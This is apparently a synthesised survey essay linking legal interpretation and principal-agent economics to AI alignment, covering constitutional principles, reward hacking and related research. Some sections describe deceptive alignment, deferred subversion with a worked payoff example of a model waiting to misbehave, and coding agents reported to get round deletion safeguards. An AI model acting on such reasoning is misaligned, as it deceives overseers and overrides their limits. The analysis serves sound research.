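Textualism is the view that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a rule's words, so a ban on vehicles in a park applies even to an ambulance coming to help a jogger. Purposivism is the view that judges should read a rule in light of its purpose. If the ban exists to protect people walking in the park, applying it to the ambulance would be perverse. Textualists can still exempt the ambulance, because American courts also have an absurdity doctrine, which lets them set aside a result that no reasonable person could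 endorse.

Canons of construction are rules of thumb for narrower questions. If the sign bans "cars and motorcycles", one canon treats the list as complete, so cyclists can come in. If a second sign admits emergency vehicles, another canon gives the specific provision priority over the general one. Canons can conflict: one gives general words their full general meaning, which might extend "vehicles" to skateboards, while under another, judges should not stretch a text to cases it leaves out.

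A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. In countries such as the United States, judges sometimes have to follow precedents they disagree with. If a higher court has already allowed a fire engine into a park despite a rule against vehicles, a judge would need a good reason to keep an ambulance out.

### Two readings of one principle

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two methods of legal interpretation for language models. Under the "narrow" method, based on textualism, the model applies a principle exactly as written, without guessing at its purpose. Under the "broad" method, based on purposivism, the model interprets the principle by what a reasonable designer would have wanted it to achieve.

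One of Anthropic's principles, as He and colleagues reword it, is "Your response must not include personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others." Here is how the two methods might apply to two invented requests:

| Request | Narrow reading of the principle | Broad reading of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| A woman pastes in her father's hospital letter and asks which tablets to give him in the morning | An answer breaks it, because it contains his medical information | An answer complies, because she already has the letter and is caring for him |
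| A man wants a message that will trick his ex-wife into revealing her new address | The message complies, because it contains no private information | The message breaks it, because it would help him obtain some |

The narrow method is stricter than the broad method in the first case and more lenient in the second, so neither is always the more cautious choice. The broad method gives better answers here, but only if the model identifies the rule's purpose correctly and the user is telling the truth. Any user can claim to be a worried daughter, and the narrow method gives the same answer whether or not they do.

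### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues measured how often different interpreters disagree. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and set aside 5,000 for testing. Five freely downloadable models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) judged whether ChatGPT's replies complied with each of 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution.

If a share $p$ of the interpreters decides that a reply complies with a rule, their disagreement is the entropy

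$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the models failed to agree on more than half of the conversations. The failure rate was highest, at 94 percent, for a rule that a reply must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

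This figure is probably weak evidence about hard moral questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet gets a reply that neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, and the models may have disagreed only about whether such a reply breaks the rule. Anthropic's original principles partly avoid this problem because they are used to choose the better of two replies, and two spreadsheet answers would be about equal. He et al. turned the comparisons into requirements, which made them easier to test but harder to apply to unrelated conversations. They do point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a principle applies.

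### Telling models how to interpret

He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods: narrow reading, broad reading, and ten canons adapted from *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03.

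| What the reply must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

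A shared method usually reduced disagreement, sometimes by about a third, but a good deal remained. No method was best for every rule. When no method was specified, all five models tended towards broad readings, though not for every rule.

He and colleagues argue that, in theory, restricting the permitted methods can't increase entropy. This is true if the restriction leaves one method that everyone applies the same way, but not in general. If ten of twelve readings approve a reply and two reject it, the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only one reading from each side raises it to 1.

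It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the legal content. The best method for the rule about caution was the canon that judges should read a text's provisions as compatible with one another, but a one-line rule has no conflicting provisions to reconcile. The extra instructions may have changed the models' answers for some other reason, perhaps because they made all the models more lenient. A control prompt of similar length with no legal method would have helped settle this, but the experiment compared the twelve methods only with a shorter prompt.

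### Rewriting the rules

Legislatures and government agencies can clarify a law that courts keep reading in different ways. He and colleagues imitated this by having a small language model rewrite five rules. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged replies under each rewritten rule twelve times, once with each method of interpretation. The rewriting model learned by reinforcement learning from the reward

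$$0.8 \times (1 - \text{average entropy}) + 0.2 \times (1 - \text{edit distance}),$$

where the edit distance measures how much of the original wording it changed. In another version, the researchers showed the rewriting model some difficult conversations, asked it for ten new wordings at a time and kept the one with the lowest entropy.

These are the best revisions, again scored on the 5,000 test conversations. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because they measure disagreement among twelve readings by one model, rather than among five models.

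| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
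| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning. For each revision in the table, most thought it had not. Rewriting the rules by prompt alone failed this check for four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand that every reply include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme", which made it easy to agree on whether a reply complied.

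### Why agreement is not correctness

The song is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that entropy measures only whether interpreters agree. It is 0 whether all twelve readings approve a reply or all twelve reject it. He and colleagues didn't collect correct answers to compare the judgements with, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent.

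The rule about torture shows how a revision can gain agreement by requiring less. The original wording requires a reply to oppose torture, so an answer about spreadsheets arguably breaks it. The revised wording clearly allows that answer, but it also allows a neutral description of a torture device written for someone who admires it, where the original might have required some disapproval. The human checkers were less sure about this revision than about most of the others.

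Averages over ordinary conversations can also hide the cases that matter. An average of 0.027 could mean that the twelve readings split evenly on 135 of the 5,000 conversations and agreed on the rest, and those 135 might be the ones that involve torture. The theoretical part of the paper handles this better because its goal is to reduce disagreement in the worst case. The researchers trained the rewriting model on difficult conversations for this reason, but their main results are averages over a random sample.

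The interpreters may also share mistakes, because twelve readings by one model are not independent, and even the panel of five contained two pairs of models from the same families. A stronger test would be to have the people who wrote a principle decide a few hundred relevant cases, then check whether the revised rule brings the models' decisions closer to theirs. Perfect agreement may not be desirable, however. He and colleagues point out that legislators sometimes choose broad words so that a law can adapt to new circumstances.

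### Learning from decided cases

Judges also rely on precedents, finding patterns in them and extending those patterns to new cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo argues that AI models extend patterns in their training data to new prompts in much the same way. When several extensions fit the precedents equally well, a judge turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and Caputo argues that alignment plays the corresponding role in AI.

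Caputo connects two alignment methods with two theories of law. Constitutional AI resembles Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which judges should find the moral principles that best explain and justify past decisions. Other researchers have begun to build collections of decided cases for models to consult, which is closer to Cass Sunstein's account of judges reasoning by analogy between cases. Caputo wants developers to combine rules and cases more carefully.

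A model would need principles as well as recorded cases. Suppose a developer records that the model was right to answer a daughter who asked about a hospital letter while caring for her father. The next user pastes in a neighbour's hospital letter that the postman delivered to him by mistake, and asks what is wrong with the neighbour. The model should answer him too if the first answer was acceptable because the user already had the letter, but not if it was acceptable because she was caring for her father. The recorded case doesn't show which fact mattered, so the model has to consult the principle and its purpose.

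Training data is a poor match for legal precedent. A precedent has authority because a court decided it, and a later court can overrule it. A model's training text includes bad arguments as well as good ones, and a claim can influence the model just by appearing often. A collection of cases that a developer has approved is much closer to legal precedent.

### Law as a coach

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, criticises people who work on alignment for usually treating law as a way to penalise bad behaviour. He thinks it can also be used to teach good behaviour, because it contains detailed guidance on how to work for someone else.

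His main example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best available room costs 1,000 dollars, while an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is far cheaper. Both bookings are legal, so the umpire has no reason to step in. Agency law is more useful, because an agent who should realise that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways ordinarily has to ask before acting.

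People who interpret a contract can consider how the parties have behaved under it without objection, so an assistant might look at which hotels the user accepted before. They can also read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would usually favour users over AI companies. The law generally puts a person's clear instructions ahead of someone else's view of what would be good for her, unless she seems unable to make the decision.

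Like Nay, Boeglin thinks AI systems can learn from decided cases. He says lawyers largely agree about what the law requires, and reports as evidence that American appeals courts uphold over 90 percent of trial courts' decisions. This figure overstates the agreement, because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge and may uphold a decision they wouldn't have made.

### A floor whose height depends on the method

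Caputo and Boeglin both helped to write *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a 2026 survey that describes three ways to use law in alignment:

1. AI systems can comply with the content of legal rules.
2. They can use methods of legal interpretation to apply any written rule, including a company's own principles.
3. Their designers can use legal concepts as a model for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy, as Boeglin does with agency law.

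The survey describes legal alignment as a "lower bound", a minimum for AI systems that other methods should add to. This makes sense for well-established prohibitions, such as the one on fraud. It is less clear for methods of interpretation, because the minimum that a rule requires depends on how one reads it. The survey lists both textualism and purposivism as options and leaves the choice between them open.

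Another open question is which jurisdiction's law an AI system should follow. Suppose a user in New York asks an assistant to record a phone call with a customer in California without telling him. New York generally allows this if one person on the call consents, but California generally requires everyone's consent. The assistant's servers may be in a third state. The survey suggests giving AI systems location data and up-to-date collections of local law, but it leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies.

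### What courts have that models lack

Legal interpretation works partly because of the institutions around it. A judge hears both sides, publishes her reasons, and knows that a higher court may reverse her. Constitutional AI uses written principles but lacks these safeguards. He et al. compare its stages to legislation, adjudication and enforcement, but the same company controls all three. The principle is also picked at random, whereas a judge must determine which law applies and which takes priority if two conflict.

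In one experiment, the same researchers told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. In the scenario, a couple asked to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the lift still, reasoning that confinement would harm them less than the virus. After sixteen simulated hours of shouting and crying, it still kept the doors shut but suggested contacting the building's managers. The experiment used a 2024 model in an artificial scenario, and a newer model might well let the couple out. But the couple had no way to ask anyone else to review GPT-4's reading of "harm".

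Models can write out their reasons, but the panel of five didn't because the researchers asked only for a yes or no and a confidence score. Boeglin acknowledges the deeper difficulty that nobody can easily tell how a model reached its decision. A judge may also hide her real motives, but the losing side can attack her published reasons on appeal, and people in later cases can rely on them.

Courts can use models without giving up these safeguards. In a 2024 insurance dispute, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. He explained this in a published opinion, where other judges could criticise it. Boeglin cites research that finds models promising as interpreters of contracts, and other research that finds them inconsistent as judges.

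He argues that legal alignment needs less legal skill and fewer procedural protections than judging, because an AI system would use law only to guide its own conduct, not to settle other people's disputes. This is reasonable for an AI system that books a hotel, but less convincing for Constitutional AI, where one model's interpretation of a principle during training can affect the answers that millions of people later receive.

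Developers could copy more of the legal system by publishing difficult cases with reasons, letting users contest refusals, and having outsiders review the disputed ones. The canons and rewritten rules that He and colleagues tested are cheaper to build than an appeals process. But without an appeals process, if an assistant refuses to read a hospital letter about a woman's sick father, she can rephrase her question, but nobody has to reconsider the refusal, and the next person in her position will have to start again.

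## Surveys, glossaries and term-by-term comparisons, 2016 to 2026

Lawyers who work on written AI rules encounter terms such as "reward hacking" and "inner alignment", and computer scientists who work with them have to learn terms such as "purposivism". Surveys, glossaries and crosswalks can help both groups. A survey divides a field into problems, a glossary defines its terms, and a crosswalk matches terms from one field with terms from another. When a match is correct, results about one term may also apply to the other, which makes crosswalks the most useful of the three. They are also the most misleading if the terms are matched wrongly.

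### From a worry to an experiment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, complained that public discussion of AI accidents concentrated on superintelligent machines and often became too speculative. They restated the worries as problems for people who train ordinary machine-learning systems. Their example was a robot that cleans an office, and they sorted its possible accidents by their cause:

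| Cause | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to finish faster |
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Checking the right objective costs too much to do often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
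| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Clean an office with harsh factory chemicals |

Some of these problems already had names. Stuart Armstrong, for example, wrote informally about "low impact agents" in 2012. Amodei and colleagues turned the idea into a penalty that a programmer could write down. The simplest version is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world and its initial state.

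Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 1 point per second. The direct route breaks a vase and takes 3 seconds, while the route around it takes 5. The robot earns 7 points by breaking the vase and 5 by avoiding it, so it takes the direct route. Now suppose the designer also subtracts 3 points for every object that is no longer as it was at the start. The robot loses 3 points for moving the box on either route, and another 3 if it breaks the vase. The direct route now earns 1 point and the longer one 2, so the robot avoids the vase.

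Writing the penalty down also makes its flaw easy to see. If someone puts a cup of coffee on the table, the robot loses 3 points, so it will take the cup away if that takes under 3 seconds. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would resist anyone's changes. They suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

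"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes a flaw in penalising a robot's influence as measured by empowerment, which is how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes has only two settings, so it adds just one bit of empowerment, however large its effect. This flaw would be hard to see from the phrase "low impact" alone.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) placed the older idea of wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, within the broader category of reward hacking. That category also covers cases such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes because it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

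The paper borrowed two ideas from economics. It compared side effects to negative externalities, the harms that a transaction imposes on outsiders, which implies that a robot needn't avoid a side effect that everyone likes. It also used Goodhart's law to explain some reward hacking. Even if bleach use had been a good measure of cleaning, a robot rewarded for the amount it uses might pour bleach down the drain. Both comparisons help explain the problem, but neither includes an economic model.

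The proposed experiments were simple enough for a student to try. In one, an agent moves a block past vases that stand in different places each time, to test whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and describes a later set of simulated worlds, AI Safety Gridworlds. One of its tasks tests whether an agent can reach its destination without changing its surroundings irreversibly.

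This approach left less room for the larger worries. Amodei and colleagues mentioned that a capable agent might recognise a trap and avoid it while misbehaving elsewhere. But none of their five problems is about a system that behaves well to win people's trust.

### What later surveys renamed

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann returned to that worry in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They thought most arguments about highly capable AI relied on abstract ideas from an earlier period of AI research, and restated them for a neural network pretrained on large amounts of data and then fine-tuned with RLHF.

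They avoided the term "mesa-optimizer", which means a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, because they found it hard to specify what would qualify. They wrote instead about "internally-represented goals". A system has these if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours. This test is looser and doesn't require finding a separate optimiser inside the network.

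Ngo and colleagues also measured part of "situational awareness", a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. They gave a March 2023 version of GPT-4 a set of two-choice questions about systems like itself, such as whether human feedback changes its weights. It answered 85 percent correctly, when guessing would get about half. The result shows that the model had the knowledge, but not that it would use it to deceive anyone. Ngo and colleagues accept that much of their argument is conjecture, but argue that waiting for clear evidence could mean waiting until the harm is severe.

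*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "learning from feedback" and "learning under distribution shift" in place of the more popular "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", to which they correspond only roughly. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective given to a system matches what its designers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the system's behaviour reflects that objective. Critics had complained that people used these older terms in different ways and that the division created unnecessary problems.

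An agent trained on a video game called CoinRun often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin when researchers had moved it elsewhere. This can be described as a failure of "inner alignment", which emphasizes what the agent learned to pursue, or as "distribution shift", which emphasizes the difference between training and testing. An engineer may find "distribution shift" more helpful because it suggests moving the coin around during training. The term is less helpful for a system that behaves well in training because it wants people to release it, since more varied training might just teach such a system to behave well in more situations.

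Ji and colleagues extend alignment to cover testing finished systems and governing their use. Their overview of alignment theory has one sentence on how alignment relates to markets and principal-agent problems. They give more space to social choice and cooperative AI, which they treat as ways to handle the values of many people.

By 2026, surveys of the links between alignment and a single other field had appeared. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* begins with the standards AI systems should meet and where those standards could come from, while the 2016 list began with accidents. The survey distinguishes designing AI systems around law from regulating the companies that build them. It lists choices a developer would have to make, such as whether it is enough that an agent will probably comply with a rule or whether compliance must be formally guaranteed. It also includes a glossary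 of legal terms for computer scientists.

### When the same word means different things

A glossary of AI terms would be harder to write because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, "alignment" has no universally accepted definition. They define it as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Ngo and colleagues define the problem as ensuring that systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. The difference matters for a system that behaves well only while people are watching. A reader who saw only Ji and colleagues' short definition might consider that system aligned, but Ji and colleagues would probably call it misaligned, since they say that alignment concerns a system's objectives.

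Definitions also differ on whose wishes count or, in economic terms, on who the principal is. Ngo and colleagues judge a system's goals by widespread human preferences about how AI should behave. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, refers to the intentions or interests of developers and deployers, while an older definition that Ji and colleagues cite refers to the user. If a shop's AI assistant follows orders to recommend wasteful but profitable washing machines, it is aligned with its deployer but misaligned with its user.

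"Reward hacking" looks more precise, but its definitions differ as well. Here is how three of them apply to three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Amodei and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat circles a lagoon to collect points | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| A program changes the memory that stores its score | Reward hacking | Not reward hacking | Reward hacking |
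| A robot breaks a vase that its reward ignores | A side effect | Probably reward hacking | Probably reward hacking |

Ngo and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a high reward by exploiting reward misspecification. They exclude tampering with the reward itself because a program could tamper with almost any reward function, so including tampering would make almost all of them count as misspecified.

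This exclusion helps anyone who wants to use contract economics. An employee who exploits a badly written bonus clause has found a gap in her contract, which better drafting could fix. Forging a payslip doesn't exploit a gap in the contract, and preventing it requires better security. Someone who applies a result about incomplete contracts to all "reward hacking" in the wider sense will include cases that don't involve such gaps.

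*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the 2016 list but replaces "reward hacking" with "reward gaming", which still means exploiting loopholes in the reward function. The 2016 paper also discusses "machine learning with contracts", meaning software that guarantees certain behaviour under stated conditions. These contracts involve no payment and have little to do with Hart's theory.

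*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that researchers agree more on narrower terms, such as "robustness". But the paper uses that word mainly for how well a model handles data unlike its training data, while Ji and colleagues also include resistance to deliberate attacks and say that a robust system should keep the right objective as well as its abilities.

### Covert and deferred subversion

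In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Paulius Rauba, Simonas Cepenas and Mihaela van der Schaar compare multi-agent AI systems with principal-agent problems term by term. They consider systems in which one AI model, the supervisor, divides a job among other models and combines their answers. The supervisor can't observe everything because the other models read material it hasn't read, it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and nobody can reliably work out a model's reasoning from its internal numbers. If the other models also have conflicting goals, the supervisor faces a principal-agent problem, as does a person who delegates work to a model.

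Researchers who study scheming had named two ways a model might exploit this. In "covert subversion", it acts against its principal's wishes now and hides what it is doing. In "deferred subversion", it behaves well now to gain trust and plans to misuse that trust later. Rauba and colleagues call both names unnecessary because they think covert subversion is just moral hazard and deferred subversion is adverse selection.

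Covert subversion matches moral hazard well, since the agent takes a hidden action that conflicts with the principal's interests. But moral hazard is a much wider term, covering an employee who works slowly when her manager is away as well as one who steals from the company and shreds the evidence. *Scheming in the wild* reports that AI coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones, which is closer to the theft than to the slow work.

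The distinction affects which remedy will work. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works, so she pays him a bonus for finding gold. An agent that can get around safeguards might also be able to fake the discovery to collect the bonus. This behaviour is correctly called moral hazard, but using that term in place of the narrower one hides the most dangerous part, which is the faking.

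Deferred subversion is a weaker match for adverse selection. In both, the principal can't tell a good agent from a bad one before trusting it, but the seller of a bad used car doesn't normally spend a long time earning the buyer's trust first. Deferred subversion is closer to economists' models of reputation, in which a bad agent imitates a good one until cheating is worth more than a good reputation. Ngo and colleagues describe similar behaviour, which they call "deceptive alignment". A system with long-term goals might seek high rewards in training so that people will trust it and release copies of it.

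The two models lead to different advice. Suppose a developer gives an AI system a small test and may later trust it with a large task. In this invented example, a misaligned system would gain 5 by misbehaving in the test, but the developer would notice and switch it off. If it passes, it has a 50 percent chance of getting the large task, where it would gain 20 by misbehaving. Waiting is therefore worth 10 on average, which is more than 5, so the system behaves well in the test.

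An aligned model and a misaligned one would both pass the test, so a developer who was 90 percent sure beforehand that the model was aligned should still be 90 percent sure afterwards. The test can separate them only if misbehaving in it is worth more to a misaligned model than waiting. The developer could make the test more tempting or the large task less tempting. If misbehaving on the large task were worth only 8, waiting would be worth 4, and the misaligned model would misbehave in the test.

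In a reputation model, good behaviour on small tasks is poor evidence of good behaviour on large ones, so the developer should keep checking as the stakes rise. Someone who thinks only of adverse selection might conclude that careful inspection before release is enough. Rauba and colleagues mention reputation only in a list of ideas for future research.

Ngo and colleagues add that a misaligned system could protect its existing goals by behaving well, because training changes a system less when it already earns high rewards. An employee doesn't have this motive for good behaviour, and it doesn't fit the usual models of adverse selection or reputation.

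Rauba and colleagues admit that adverse selection and moral hazard are harder to tell apart for AI, because the notion of a "contract" is ill-defined. They suggest treating a model's public release as the contract. Hiding misalignment before release would then be adverse selection, and hiding actions afterwards would be moral hazard. But deferred subversion begins before release and ends after it. Developers can also retrain a released model, which might change its type, and a supervisor that starts another model for a ten-second job doesn't release anything.

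They also answer the objection that AI models may not be the rational agents of economic theory. They argue that the assumption of rationality may suit AI better than people, because developers train these models to optimise objective functions. But this describes the training procedure, and the trained model may not maximise its training objective or anything else.

The paper borrows vocabulary and a textbook model, and leaves the design of contracts for AI agents to later work. Its classification is still useful because economists who read about covert subversion will recognise much of the problem. The comparison below covers matches from economics, law, game theory and voting theory. It also shows where each match fails, because a list of paired terms would hide the objections.

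| AI term | Academic term | Who proposed the match | What carries over | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Incomplete contract | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Designers should expect gaps and plan to revise the reward | Retraining can change a system's goals, but a new contract doesn't change what an employee wants |
| Rewarding only what is easy to measure | Multi-tasking | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | A strong reward for measured work can crowd out other work | A weaker reward helps only if the system already tends to do the other work |
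| Common-sense limits on a task | Implied terms | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Standards from outside the instructions can fill gaps | Fines and lost jobs don't deter a robot |
| Side effects | Negative externalities | Amodei and colleagues | What matters is harm to others, not every change | A tax can deter a company that wants money, but a robot's designer must build the harm into its objective |
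| Reward hacking | Goodhart's law | Amodei and colleagues | A measure can become unreliable when a system optimises it | The law doesn't cover a system that alters its own score |
| Fitting one score to many people's comparisons | Borda count | Siththaranjan and others | A theorem shows that both put answers in the same order | Developers collect few comparisons and fit one network to all answers |
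| Agreements between AI agents | Conditional commitments | Dafoe and colleagues | Agents can promise to cooperate only if others do | Each agent needs a reliable way to check what the other will do |
| Applying an AI constitution | Statutory interpretation | He and colleagues | A shared method of reading usually reduces disagreement | No independent court reviews the model's reading |
| Covert subversion | Moral hazard | Rauba and colleagues | The principal can't see a harmful action | A bonus for good results fails if the agent can fake them |
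| Deferred subversion | Adverse selection | Rauba and colleagues | The principal can't tell good agents from bad ones | The agent builds a reputation over time and may be protecting its goals from retraining |

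## Who read and used these papers

Evidence about who read and used papers connecting AI alignment to economics, law and philosophy is patchy. Three literature counts cover parts of AI research, but none was designed to study papers that link alignment to these fields. The rest of the evidence comes from citations, authors' careers, company documents and legislation.

### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the distance between two groups that work on alignment. The safety group studies problems such as deceptive systems and loss of control, and the ethics group studies fairness, accountability and harms that AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics.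 Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

In a map of collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1 percent of the links connected authors in the same group. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors alone and 68.2 percent for ethics authors.

By these three percentages, about 469 of every 1,000 links join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join a safety author to an ethics author. About 83 percent of links therefore stay within a group, compared with about 51 percent if authors had chosen partners without regard to field, so the divide looks real. But these categories don't include mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the people in the network. The calculation must have left them out or assigned each of them to one side. The "mixed" label is broad, since one ethics keyword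 in an otherwise ordinary safety paper is enough to qualify. Even so, omitting the mixed category from the headline figure probably makes the field look more divided than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the groups depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. (The abstract refers to 5 percent of papers, but the results concern authors.) When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many co-authors, as is common in networks. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

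As Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, co-authorship doesn't measure what people learn by reading. Their data wouldn't show, for example, that an engineer read about incomplete contracts and then planned to revise a reward function. The study also covers only work from 2020 onward, which excludes the contract paper and its 2019 conference version, and it covers no journals of economics, law or philosophy.

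### What the databases miss

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched more widely, using two large indexes of peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, partly to catch research from outside computer science. They found 2,666 papers by the time the search closed on 1 November 2023, and added 117 more by following references to and from eleven influential works. They then read through all of them and kept 383.

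A review of AI safety papers concluded that the research is not mainly about human extinction. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their rewards or resist correction.

The search terms probably account for some of this. Every paper from the indexes had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did exclude papers that didn't clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, which should have removed many irrelevant ones. Their categories include one for purely philosophical research, which covers work on value alignment and on whether AI systems could be legal persons, but none for economics or law. The totals therefore wouldn't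 show whether a paper on contracts had been counted under "theoretical frameworks".

Both studies left out internet forums, where much of the theory first appeared. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum alongside 707 research papers. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in the papers. The exchange about agency theory between Christiano, Hanson, Armstrong, and Carlier and Davidson took place almost entirely on blogs and forums, so a search of peer-reviewed journals would miss nearly all of it.

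### Following three papers

Citations can show influence between people who have never worked together, but only if someone reads the sentence around each one. An author may cite a paper because a proof depends on it, or just to acknowledge that somebody noticed a parallel. Here is how six later works used the 2018 contract paper, Gabriel's 2020 paper on values, and the 2020 agenda for cooperative AI:

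| Later work | Bridging paper | How it used the paper | Shared author |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCroix and Bengio | Contracts | Reversed the comparison to give advice on economic policy | No |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Contracts | Turned the idea of an incomplete objective into a theorem | Yes |
| Stanczak and colleagues | Contracts | Built an argument about language models on it | Yes |
| *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* | Values | Disputed the definition of values and proposed another | No |
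| Weidinger and colleagues | Values | Tested one of the procedures on people | Yes |
| *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* | Values | Organised the survey around the technical and normative problems | Yes |
| *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* | Contracts | Cited it for the remark that law and alignment both face principal-agent problems | Yes |
| *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* | Cooperative AI | Listed it among agendas that draw on other fields | Only with the 2021 version |

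Six of the eight uses engage with the original paper's argument, and the other two only acknowledge it. But four of those six are in work that shares an author with the original paper. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who wrote the contract paper, account for much of its later use.

This is a small sample of works that deal closely with the same subjects, so it almost certainly overstates how often people who cite these papers use them. It also can't show what proportion of citing works in any field use them. A proper study would draw a random sample from a database's full list of citing works, have two readers classify each citation independently, and count self-citations separately.

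The cooperative AI agenda by Dafoe and colleagues does poorly in the table, but this has little to do with its influence. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in its summary of the agenda, credits it with the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose grantees may work on problems from the agenda without citing it.

### The same people again

Several names recur across subjects that otherwise have separate literatures:

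| Person | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Gillian Hadfield | Incomplete contracts, silly rules, cooperative AI, language models as parties to contracts, legal alignment |
| Iason Gabriel | Whose values to follow, the veil of ignorance experiment, legal alignment |
| Lewis Hammond | Risks from many interacting agents, legal alignment |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | The review of 383 safety papers, legal alignment |

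All four co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey with 17 authors. The survey cites work on contracts, cooperation and law together partly because the three fields have converged to some extent, and partly because of who wrote it.

Research centres made some of these partnerships easier. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield worked in different disciplines at universities several hundred miles apart, but both listed the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence as an affiliation on the contract paper. By 2026 the legal survey could draw on people from the Institute for Law & AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and an AI governance group at Oxford, as well as university departments. Such centres pay for work that a law school or a computer science department might consider outside its field. They also make the field depend on a few sources of money and on the continued interest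 of people like Hadfield.

### Inside the AI companies

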